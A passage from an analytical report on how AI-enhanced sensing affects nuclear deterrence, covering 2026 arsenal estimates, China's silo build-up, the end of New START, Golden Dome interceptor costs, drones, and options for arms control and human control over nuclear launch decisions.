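| 5% (crisis) | 84% | 5% | 99.8% |

A single alarm leaves the chance of a real attack well below the 30 percent threshold in a calm period, but raises it above even the 80 percent threshold in a crisis. If a second system then shows nothing, the chance falls back to 5 percent. AI could make this check faster and more accurate by comparing data from many sensors. Horowitz adds that detecting a launch sooner would give leaders more time to think. But if engineers train both systems on the same simulated attacks, the systems may make the same mistakes, in which case the second will provide much less protection than the table suggests.

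Better sensing can also expose preparations for a surprise attack. An attacker might need to move aircraft, send submarines to sea or ready missiles, and a rival that sees this can scatter its launchers. Suppose good warning gives the rival an even chance of scattering them in time. The attacker is then equally likely to lose 30 or 80, so its average loss from striking first rises to 55, and the threshold rises from 30 to 55 percent.

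A state can therefore benefit from helping its enemy see an attack coming. Schelling compared this to two business partners who don't fully trust each other and put separate padlocks on their shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it, because otherwise they can't do business. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (1960), he noted that thinking about arms control had recently changed a great deal, largely because of a new focus on guarding against surprise attack.

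Warning helps most when a state's forces can survive an attack without being fired first. The introduction to Schelling's *Meteors, Mischief, and War* presents survivable forces as protection against accidental war, false alarms and attacks launched out of fear. Leaders can use the extra minutes to check an alarm if they know that enough submarines or missile trucks will survive, but they may use that time to launch if they think they are about to lose everything.

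Sensors are also better at showing movement than intentions. A satellite may show that a rival's launchers have left their garages, but crews would move them out whether they were preparing to attack or hiding from an attack they feared.

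## Are nuclear-armed states already racing in response?

An arms buildup is a race only if one side builds because the other has built. Two arsenals can grow at the same time without either government reacting to the other, since each may be replacing worn-out missiles or arming against a third country. Richardson's arms-race equations allow for this, because grievances alone can increase both sides' arms.

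The timing of a weapons programme is one clue to whether it is a response to a rival, but a missile can take ten years to develop, so the event that prompted it may be long past. The choice of weapon is often more revealing, because a state that fears missile defences needs different equipment from one that fears attacks on its launchers. Governments' stated reasons are also evidence, though most governments describe their own programmes as defensive. It is hardest to establish whether a state would have built the same weapons anyway.

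The world had about 9,745 usable warheads in January 2026, roughly 130 more than a year earlier, according to estimates in *World nuclear forces*, a yearbook chapter by Kristensen and Korda (2026) for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

| Country | Usable warheads | Change during 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | Up, partly because of a revised estimate |
| United States | 3,700 | Roughly stable |
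| China | 620 | Up by about 20 |
| France | 290 | Stable |
| Britain | 225 | No known increase |
| India | 190 | Small increase |
| Pakistan | 170 | Stable |
| Israel | 90 | Stable |
| North Korea | 60 | Probably up |

Kristensen and Korda attribute modernization to ageing weapons, lobbying, the lack of treaties and, "perhaps most importantly", each state's wish to protect its second-strike capability as its rivals improve. Their judgment covers nine countries, and the evidence for it varies widely among them.

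### China

In March 2020 China began building three fields of missile silos in its northern deserts. The fields have 320 silos, and China is adding 30 more in the mountains for older liquid-fuel missiles. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists calls this, together with new bases for mobile missiles, the largest expansion of the Chinese arsenal ever.

The number of warheads has grown less steadily. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 by 2030. To go from 620 to 1,000 by the end of 2030, China would have to add about 76 a year, nearly four times as many as it added in 2025. American forecasts have been too high before. In 1999 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China would have more than 460 warheads by 2020, but the Pentagon counted only a little over 200 that year.

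The Pentagon also says China has probably loaded missiles into more than 100 of the new silos. The Bulletin's researchers searched commercial satellite images and found no sign of widespread loading, although crews could have loaded the missiles when no satellite was overhead.

China says it "never has and never will engage in any nuclear arms race", according to The Wire China's *Why China's Nuclear Ambitions Are Worrying the World*. Its official policy is to keep its forces at the minimum its security requires, but it has never said how large that minimum is. China could therefore double its arsenal without changing its policy if it thought a rival's sensors and missiles were improving.

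Chinese writings suggest that fear of attack is one motive. CSIS finds that Chinese strategists increasingly worry about American non-nuclear weapons, in addition to the concerns about American AI described earlier. The location of the silos fits this worry, since they are farther inland than nearly all of China's other long-range missile bases and beyond the range of American conventional cruise missiles.

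But silos are a poor defence against accurate nuclear warheads, and CSIS expects almost none to survive an American nuclear attack. They make more sense if China plans to launch its missiles on warning of an attack. The Pentagon thinks it does, and cites China's quick-firing solid-fuel missiles, a likely total of five early-warning satellites by early 2025, and military exercises. In one exercise in November 2021, a missile battalion learned that an enemy strike would "kill" it in five minutes, and its commander ordered an immediate launch instead of the usual evacuation. The Bulletin's researchers reply that such training may only prepare crews to fire quickly in a crisis, and that China could keep its present policy even with many new silos.

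AI is unlikely to be the main reason for China's silos. Construction began only three years after the Pentagon started Maven, and a silo doesn't hide a missile from satellites. Older developments explain the silos better, including more accurate American warheads and the 2002 US withdrawal from the treaty limiting missile defences. The recent Chinese papers about American AI may have more influence on what China builds next.

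China also has motives that have little to do with survival. The Bulletin lists national prestige and improvements in Indian and Russian forces, and Zhang stresses leaders' views of who the main adversary is. China has also passed up a quick way to add warheads. It had the technology to put several on each missile by the early 1980s but did not deploy a missile that carried more than one until 2014, and Kristensen and Korda think the missiles in the new silo fields carry only one each.

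### The end of New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. President Putin had offered to keep observing its main limits while the two sides negotiated. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that President Trump turned this down and that Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a new kind of arms control that included China. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, says that the war in Ukraine and American concern about having enough weapons to deal with China's build-up both helped block an extension. This is evidence that the United States is reacting to China, though so far the reaction has affected American policy more than the number of American warheads.

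In February the United States and Russia reportedly had an informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months (Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over*, 2026). When the six months were up, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making new proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). Russia's envoy in Geneva had already accused Washington of wanting to use its "breakaway nuclear capability", probably meaning its ability to load stored warheads onto existing missiles, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026).

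In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that US-Russia arms control talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026) and laid out no steps towards limits (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026).

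The end of the treaty makes a race easier but doesn't prove that one has begun. Most American spending goes to replacing old weapons, which the United States would probably have done whatever Russia and China built. Its new land-based missile, Sentinel, is at least four years late and about 81 percent over its original cost, so the Minuteman III missiles it is meant to replace will have to serve until at least 2050. A planned nuclear cruise missile for ships or submarines could more plausibly be part of a race. Depending on its warhead, it could cause the first significant increase in the American stockpile since 1996.

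The treaty also supplied official figures on both sides' deployed forces. Without them, each government has to rely more on its own intelligence, as the United States did before it discovered that the missile gap didn't exist.

### Russia's answer to missile defence

When Putin announced several unusual nuclear weapons in March 2018, he presented them as a response to the American withdrawal from the missile defence treaty 16 years earlier. The weapons fit that explanation, because each offers a way around defences built to stop ordinary missiles:

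- **Burevestnik** is a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Russia says that in October 2025 it flew 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours, roughly the speed of an airliner. That is much too slow for a surprise attack on missile silos, but it could work for retaliation.
- **Poseidon** is a nuclear-powered torpedo, which Russia claims to have tested in the same month. The first submarine designed to carry it left its construction hall in November 2025 after a decade of work.
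- **Avangard** is a glider that a missile releases at the edge of space and that can change course on its way down. Russia says two regiments had it by the end of 2023.
- **Sarmat** is a heavy missile that Putin has suggested could reach the United States over the South Pole, avoiding radars that face north. It is more than eight years late, and most of its tests have failed, though one succeeded in May 2026.

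It is less clear that Russia needed new weapons to get past US missile defences. The United States has only 44 interceptors designed to protect its territory from long-range missiles, while Russia has thousands of warheads. Russian planners may have been preparing for much larger defences, but prestige and the interests of weapons makers could also explain the programmes.

Missile defence doesn't explain everything Russia is building either. The Oreshnik, a shorter-range missile that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, is aimed at Europe. Russia first fired it at Ukraine in November 2024 and began deploying it in Belarus in December 2025. Both moves look meant more to intimidate than to protect.

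### Golden Dome

In January 2025 Trump ordered the Pentagon to design a missile defence, later named Golden Dome, with large numbers of interceptors in orbit. He justified the order partly by citing the new delivery systems that America's rivals were developing. Russia developed some of those systems in response to earlier American defences, so this is the clearest case of action and reaction, though it has unfolded over more than 20 years.

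Each satellite would carry a small rocket to ram an enemy missile while its engines were still burning. This would solve the decoy problem, because the missile would not yet have released any decoys or warheads. But most satellites would be over the wrong part of the Earth at the time of the launch. Stein, Lewis and Lair, in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, calculate how many would be needed using a method that two American physicists, Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller, published in 1990. An interceptor can hit only missiles within its reach:

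reach = interceptor speed × (missile's burn time − delay before firing)

To have one interceptor within reach of each missile, the defender then needs roughly

interceptors = 4 × missiles × sin(latitude) × (Earth's radius / reach)²

The latitude is that of the northernmost launch site. For China's densest silo field, which has 110 silos, this gives the following results:

| Assumptions | Burn time | Delay | Interceptor speed | Interceptors | Cost before launch |
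|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very favourable to the defender | 190 seconds | 15 seconds | 8 km/s | 6,100 | $8 billion |
| More realistic | 190 seconds | 30 seconds | 4 km/s | 29,000 | $38 billion |
| Same, but China uses faster-burning missiles | 100 seconds | 30 seconds | 4 km/s | 154,000 | $200 billion |

For comparison, SpaceX's Starlink, the largest satellite network, has about 10,500 satellites. The costs are based on $1.3 million per interceptor, which Stein and colleagues consider unrealistically low. A proposal by the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton would cost almost $12 million per interceptor, including development, which would raise the middle figure to about $350 billion. Satellites in such low orbits last about five years, so the United States would have to replace a fifth of them every year. Firing two interceptors at each missile, in case one missed, would double all the totals.

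In the middle row, each extra missile deployed would require about 270 more interceptors, costing about $350 million, excluding launch. China would gain from the exchange if it could build a missile and silo for less than that. Shortening the burn time might be cheaper still. The physicist Richard Garwin estimated that a missile with a 100-second burn would be only 5 percent heavier but would force the defender to buy five times as many interceptors. By Jervis's reasoning, these ratios favour the states that Golden Dome is meant to defend against, so they have strong reason to respond rather than give up.

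So far the response to Golden Dome itself has been mostly verbal. China says the programme shows that the United States wants "absolute security", and in May 2025 China and Russia jointly called it deeply destabilizing. In September 2025 China paraded a new missile, the DF-61. Some analysts think each of its warheads has its own small rocket to steer it, which would make a single interceptor unlikely to destroy them all. But Trump had ordered Golden Dome only eight months earlier, too little time to develop a missile, and Russia tested a similar design in 2017. Both countries were probably preparing for American defences long before the order.

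Stein and colleagues expect further responses, such as extra warheads, cheap unarmed missiles to use up interceptors, and weapons that attack satellites. Soviet scientists recommended much the same mix in the 1980s, and Chinese officials reportedly said they would copy it. Adding missiles and warheads would leave each side able to retaliate. Attacks on satellites are more worrying because they could also blind the sensors that warn of a nuclear attack.

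### France and Britain

In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron said that France would enlarge its arsenal of about 290 warheads. According to Perry World House, he linked the increase to a policy of "forward deterrence" meant to strengthen the security of other European countries. France also plans to add two squadrons of nuclear-capable aircraft by 2035. These steps respond to Russia and to doubts about American protection, but there is little sign that France fears its submarines are becoming vulnerable. Extra aircraft would do little to address that fear, because airfields are much easier to find than submarines.

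Britain raised the ceiling on its stockpile from 225 to 260 warheads in 2021, citing "technological and doctrinal threats". The government didn't say which technologies it meant, and better Russian missile defences would explain the change at least as well as better submarine detection.

### India and Pakistan

India's newer missiles are aimed mainly at China, but they also worry Pakistan. In March 2024 India tested the Agni-V with several warheads. It has also begun keeping missiles in sealed canisters, which make them quicker to fire. SIPRI estimates that India may now have 12 warheads mounted on missiles in peacetime, according to The Wire's *India Deploys 12 Nuclear Warheads Mounted on Missiles During Peacetime*. Kristensen and Korda think these warheads are on a single submarine that patrols occasionally. Putting warheads to sea makes sense if India fears for its land-based forces, but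 India had wanted nuclear submarines for decades before AI improved sensing.

The threat to Pakistan includes both detection and attack. South Asian Voices, a website on the region's security, applied Lieber and Press's argument to India's radar satellites, accurate missiles, multiple warheads and missile defences. It concluded that Pakistan's main concern was whether its weapons could survive a first strike. India's conventional strikes in May 2025 gave Pakistan another reason to worry. Kristensen and Korda write that the strikes hit air and missile bases that analysts believe have nuclear roles, a stronger claim than most accounts make.

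Pakistan's clearest response is the Ababeel, a missile designed to carry several warheads. After the first test in January 2017, the military said the missile was meant to keep Pakistan's missiles effective as missile defences spread in the region. Pakistan did not test it again for more than six years, which suggests that it lacked either the urgency or the technical ability to race. It is also developing nuclear weapons for use at sea. After the 2025 conflict, it announced a new army command for conventional rockets, which looks like a direct reaction to India's strikes but adds no nuclear weapons.

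### Sensors and drones

The race most directly tied to finding hidden forces is in space. China launched 400 military-related satellites in two years, and the US agency that runs spy satellites reported launching more than 200 over a similar period. Both countries would want these satellites even if neither had nuclear weapons, because they would help find ships and aircraft in a war over Taiwan.

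Attempts to blind satellites are better evidence of fear. Russia developed a truck-mounted laser called Peresvet to dazzle the satellites that look for its mobile missiles. In 2019 its defence minister said that at least five mobile missile divisions had the laser. China has laser sites that may have a similar purpose. In February 2026 North Korea announced that it wanted "special assets" for attacking enemy satellites.

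Drone programmes are responses too, but mostly to conventional threats. In August 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous weapons within two years. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defence secretary, said it would help overcome China's advantage in "mass", its greater numbers of ships, missiles and people. Replicator had reportedly delivered only hundreds of weapons by its deadline. In June 2025 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in its 2026 budget. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth justified a faster drone programme by pointing to the millions of drones that America's adversaries make each year. China publishes no comparable budget, but it showed uncrewed combat aircraft and large underwater drones at a military parade in 2025.

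Ukraine and Russia build drones on a far larger scale. Ukraine's defence ministry said it bought more than 1.5 million small attack drones in 2024 and planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025. Putin said that Russian forces received more than 1.5 million drones of all kinds in 2024. Each side is plainly responding to the other, but their buildup is not an arms race under Huntington's definition, which covers only peacetime.

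The war also affects countries that aren't fighting in it. Kempkey and colleagues argue that smaller wars speed up military competition by showing which AI weapons work, and that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already share what they learn. Their evidence for the spread of AI itself is thinner. Their best-documented examples of fighters carrying drone methods from one conflict to another involve the spread of human skill rather than AI.

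**Building more drones than a rival may bring a disproportionate advantage.** During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester reasoned that when every weapon can fire at any enemy weapon, a force's strength grows with the square of its size. If 1,000 drones fight 800 equally good ones until one side has none left, the larger force would have √(1,000² − 800²), or 600, left. A 25 percent lead in production therefore leaves the winner with most of its force, which gives its rival a strong reason to close the gap. Large numbers of drones can also overwhelm a base's defences, as missile salvos can.

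Real drones rarely fight each other in this way, and they need operators, radio links and targets. Ukraine's drones became less effective when their satellite support was disrupted, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026), and building more of the same drones wouldn't have fixed that.

Designs also go out of date. Bracken observes that no technological advantage lasts long, because rivals copy it or find something better. If a country makes 100,000 drones a month and each design works for six months before the enemy learns to jam it, the country can never have more than 600,000 useful drones, however many it has in storage. The advantage then goes to the country with the most adaptable factories. These would be harder to count than battleships or silos, so a rival might overestimate them.

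Most of these drones have little to do with nuclear deterrence. They fly a few tens of kilometres, so they can threaten nuclear forces only if someone smuggles them close, as Ukraine did.

### How much of this comes from fear of being found?

Fear of being found and struck has probably contributed most to China's build-up. It also helps to explain Pakistan's work on sea-based weapons and Russia's lasers. France's increase and the replacement of old American missiles have other causes, while Russia's unusual weapons respond mainly to missile defence. Missile defence raises a related fear, since a state can lose its ability to retaliate if its missiles are destroyed before launch or intercepted afterwards, but hiding the missiles better would not protect them from interception.

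The effect on the number of warheads has been modest. Even if China added all of its roughly 20 new warheads in 2025 because it feared a disarming strike, they make up a small share of the worldwide increase of 130, and much of the rest reflects a revised estimate of Russia's stockpile. Warhead counts are an incomplete measure, though, because China's silos and warning satellites could change how a crisis unfolds without adding warheads.

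AI can explain only a small part of what states have built so far. China's silos, Pakistan's Ababeel and Russia's lasers all date from 2020 or earlier, when AI played a much smaller part in military intelligence. Any missiles or submarines that governments have ordered because of recent advances in AI may not appear until the 2030s. Decoys and tunnels could appear much sooner, but if they are well made, outsiders will be able to count few of them.

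## What force choices and agreements could reduce the danger?

A state can act alone to make its nuclear force harder to destroy. Press recommends a mix of hardened and mobile weapons, partly because the mix makes an attack harder to time. Suppose an attacker can destroy silos in ten minutes but needs two days to hunt down mobile launchers. If it starts with the silos, the launcher crews have two days to fire back. If it starts with the launchers, the defender has warning that the silos may be next.

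Press would keep the United States' present combination of silos, submarines and bombers. He would also like mobile land-based missiles, but expects political opposition. For a country with advanced technology and a smaller budget, he suggests nuclear cruise missiles on attack submarines, mobile land-based missiles, and bombs stored in vaults under hardened aircraft shelters. Extra shelters would also help. If 40 aircraft can move secretly among 120 shelters, an attacker who fires two missiles at each shelter needs 240 missiles, instead of the 80 needed for 40 shelters.

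Bombers can also scatter in a crisis. Press values this partly because it signals concern, though he admits it could escalate the crisis. Commanders can recall bombers after take-off, which they can't do with missiles.

Better communications can be as useful as more missiles. If 20 launchers survive an attack and each has a 50 percent chance of receiving its orders, ten can fire on average. A second, independent and equally reliable communications route raises the average to 15.

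Press thinks a force built this way doesn't need launch on warning. A government can give up that policy on its own, but its rivals can't verify the change, so they may keep planning as if the policy were still in place.

### Are smaller, equal arsenals safer?

During the Cold War, only nuclear weapons could destroy hardened sites, so equal cuts to nuclear arsenals removed attacking weapons along with their targets. Press argues that once conventional weapons can also destroy those sites, a nuclear treaty removes targets but leaves many of the weapons that threaten them.

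Suppose each side keeps all its nuclear missiles in silos, with one warhead each. The table compares two attacks. In the nuclear attack, one side fires one missile at each of the other's silos, and each missile has an 80 percent chance of destroying its target. In the conventional attack, it spreads 400 conventional missiles as evenly as possible across those silos, and each missile has a 50 percent chance of destroying its target.

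| Nuclear missiles on each side | Silos that survive the nuclear attack | Silos that survive the conventional attack |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 160 | 600 |
| 200 | 40 | 50 |
| 100 | 20 | 6 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.2 |

In this example, an attacker that strikes with nuclear missiles uses up its whole arsenal and still faces retaliation. If it attacks the 50 silos with conventional weapons instead, it keeps all 50 of its nuclear missiles and has an 82 percent chance of leaving its rival with none. The example describes a possible future, because it assumes a 50 percent success rate against silos that today's conventional weapons probably can't achieve.

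Supporters of arms control can reply that a treaty could limit conventional missiles as well. If each side had only 100 of them, about 12 of the 50 silos would survive. New START did this to a small extent. Its limits covered conventional warheads on long-range ballistic missiles but not conventional cruise missiles, which the United States would want in large numbers for a war over Taiwan. Negotiators could also cut silo missiles first and keep the weapons that are harder to find. The table also leaves out a drawback of large arsenals. A war fought with 800 nuclear missiles on each side would kill far more people than one fought with 50.

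### Limits on sensing and strike

In *The Standstill Conundrum*, Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, suggests three kinds of agreement for a time when hidden forces are becoming easier to find. States could promise not to target each other's retaliatory forces. They could make their behaviour more predictable by exchanging information and setting up secure links between leaders. They could also limit the technologies themselves, although she concedes that the history of such limits "is not encouraging".

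**Submarine sanctuaries.** Rivals could agree to keep their submarine hunters out of certain waters. Russia and China would gain most, because their missile submarines stay near home. If only 100 drones secretly entered a sanctuary of 1 million square kilometres, they would need about four months for a 95 percent chance of finding a submarine, compared with 12 days for the 1,000 drones in the earlier example. But keeping submarines in a sanctuary also narrows the search. A rival that broke the agreement could find a submarine there about 20 times faster than one that might be anywhere in 20 million square kilometres of ocean.

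The sanctuary's owner could prove a violation only by detecting quiet intruders, and a navy that can do this reliably has less need for an agreement. In a conventional war, the sanctuary would also protect warships and attack submarines that the other side wanted to sink.

Navies could agree not to trail each other's missile submarines, even in waters they share. Countries with noisy submarines would benefit most. Covert trailing leaves little evidence unless the two submarines collide, so a ban would work best against methods that the target can detect, such as active sonar and surface drones. Navies would also lose peacetime practice, which would make them less effective against all submarines in a war.

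**Limits on satellites** would mainly help countries that rely on mobile launchers. By the Congressional Budget Office's formula, cutting a fleet of large radar satellites from 50 to 20 would reduce the share of time it can see a typical place from 55 to 27 percent. Other countries could count the satellites and estimate the size of their antennas, but they could not check the software. The same satellites find ships and help to check treaties, so a strict limit would weaken both conventional forces and arms control.

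The best precedent for limiting interceptors is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. It allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two missile defence sites each, with up to 100 interceptors per site, and a 1974 amendment cut this to one site. It also banned defences based in space, at sea or in the air. Each side could use satellites to check the other's compliance because the sites and their radars were large and took years to build.

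Early-warning radars can also guide interceptors, so the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required new ones to be on the edge of the country and face outwards, where they could detect an attack but were badly placed for the second role. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large Soviet radar deep inside Siberia, and six years later the Soviet government admitted that it violated the treaty. A similar rule is harder to write for satellites, because the same orbit suits both warning and targeting.

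The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 because it wanted defences against smaller states, and a new limit on interceptors would have to allow for such defences. With 100 interceptors that each succeed 55 percent of the time, the United States could fire four at each of 25 North Korean warheads and stop about 24. Against 300 Chinese warheads, it would stop only about 55. A limit of 100 could therefore protect China's ability to retaliate while keeping some defence against North Korea, though decoys would weaken that defence. Ships would complicate the limit because some interceptors they carry for conventional war might also work against long-range missiles.

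**Pledges not to attack command systems** would most help countries with few backup communications. They would be very hard to verify, because a government that finds a hacker in its network may not be able to tell spying from preparation for an attack. They would also restrict conventional operations wherever nuclear and conventional forces share a radar, satellite or bunker, and a state could abuse them by moving conventional commanders into sites the pledges cover. Keeping nuclear and conventional command networks separate would make the pledges easier to honour.

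### Human control over nuclear use

The most widely accepted limit on military AI is that humans should decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said they would keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear use. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should make that decision. Russia has made no such pledge. Perry World House noted in November 2026 that governments find it relatively easy to disavow AI that launches nuclear weapons by itself, but haven't formally committed to renouncing it.

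The UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, passed on 1 December 2025 with 118 votes in favour, nine against and 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States and Russia were among the opponents. The American delegation had objected to a related resolution, arguing that it could lead to centralized global control of the technology.

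Keeping humans in control of nuclear launch decisions makes it less likely that faulty software will start a nuclear war, but it doesn't make missiles harder to find. A state could keep a promise of human control while using AI to track all its rival's launchers. The threshold for striking first would also be the same whether a president or a computer did the calculation.

The pledges also don't guarantee that leaders will have enough time or good advice. In an editorial for the Arms Control Association, Daryl Kimball warns that software may give commanders under pressure a list of options that omits more creative solutions. He calls human control necessary but insufficient, and notes that states have not agreed on what it means. He proposes a formal, ideally binding commitment and technical talks on automatic "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation.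 He also wants states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation, a change that would do more to give leaders time.

### Talks on autonomous weapons

The UN describes autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. Most countries want rules for them. In 2024, only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against a General Assembly resolution on the subject, while China, India, Israel, Ukraine and 11 others abstained, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). The General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) passed by 164 votes to six, with seven abstentions. According to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 163 states supported a later resolution.

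These resolutions aren't binding. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. In September 2026 they agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons (AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026)). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed negotiating a binding treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 98 states supported this or were open to it. The United States preferred voluntary rules, and Russia argued that existing law was enough.

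The conference ended in Geneva on 21 November. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the final hours from a treaty campaigner's viewpoint. At about 2 a.m., delegates were considering a plan to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" in the text, and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

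Government experts now have until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will decide later whether it should be binding. The Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that others might view it less favorably.

Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons might do little to protect hidden nuclear forces, because finding them doesn't require such weapons. An unarmed drone can follow a submarine without engaging it, and software can find a missile truck but leave the decision to fire to an officer. The treaty could do more to prevent autonomous weapons from firing at each other faster than people can intervene.

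### The dispute over counterforce

Many American defence specialists reject limits that would weaken counterforce. Trachtenberg (2024), in *The Rejection of Intentional Population Targeting for “Tripolar” Deterrence*, presents their case with two former Pentagon officials, Keith Payne and John Harvey. Harvey argues that destroying an enemy's weapons could limit damage to the United States and its allies if deterrence failed. He doubts that a disarming strike on Russia is possible, but thinks the United States could develop the ability to carry one out against some other countries. Allies may also find American protection more believable if the United States can limit harm to its own cities.

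Payne adds that Russia's leaders care most about their military forces and political power, so a deterrent has to threaten those. He thinks the main alternative, deliberately threatening cities, is immoral and less effective.

Critics think counterforce provokes the build-ups it is supposed to counter. Lieber and Press wrote in 2023 that planning only for counterforce would probably cause an arms race between the United States, Russia and China. If destroying a silo takes two warheads, the United States needs 200 more warheads to target 100 new Chinese silos. Russia then has to consider that those warheads could be aimed at its own silos. James Acton argued the same year that targeting nuclear forces and command systems creates serious risks without improving deterrence.

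Payne replies that Soviet leaders built what their own strategy required, whatever the United States did. He quotes Harold Brown, a former defence secretary, who said "when we build, they build, when we cut, they build". This is good reason to doubt that rivals would always match American restraint. But rivals can also react by changing where they put their weapons or what kinds they build, as China may have done with its inland silos and Russia with weapons designed to get around missile defence.

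Payne also argues that fear of an American attack wouldn't make a rational enemy strike first, because doing so would bring on the destruction it hoped to avoid. The argument is persuasive for an all-out attack on the United States, because American submarines would survive to retaliate. It is less persuasive for launch on warning or letting field commanders fire on their own authority, since a frightened government could adopt either policy without intending to start a war.

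The Pentagon remains interested in more limited nuclear strikes. In August 2026 its policy chief, Elbridge Colby, said the United States would focus on "rationally employable, limited options", Perry World House reports. Such options could mean striking only a few military targets, which doesn't require the ability to disarm China.

### Verification and US-Chinese measures

Past arms control treaties depended on physical measurements. For example, a 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). No comparable test can show what a military AI system will do. Methods for studying how neural networks work internally don't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.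 Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to work with arms control specialists on new ways to verify agreements.

AI-enabled sensors could help to check limits on missiles and launchers, as *The Standstill Conundrum* points out. Detecting a violation is much easier than finding every launcher for a disarming strike. Suppose a country hides 20 illegal launchers, and its rival has a 10 percent chance of finding each. The rival has an 88 percent chance of finding at least one, which is enough to expose the violation, but almost no chance of finding all 20. States could therefore allow enough sensing to enforce a treaty without making a disarming strike possible.

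A rival can count mobile launchers without being able to see them all the time. Under the 1991 START treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union could ask each other to display launchers in the open at their bases, where satellites could see them. Crews could still hide the launchers they took on patrol.

Perry World House has begun a project to identify measures on AI and nuclear weapons that Washington and Beijing might both accept. It doubts that Cold War treaties can be adapted to three major nuclear powers, and sees more promise in building on governments' existing concern about AI. It thinks people often overstate two obstacles to an agreement: governments may want to stay flexible while the technology is new, and private companies control much of its development. Armed forces adopt new technology slowly, so an agreement need not become obsolete as fast as the latest AI model. Companies'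 safety standards and testing methods are partly public, so governments could refer to them in an agreement without revealing secret programmes.
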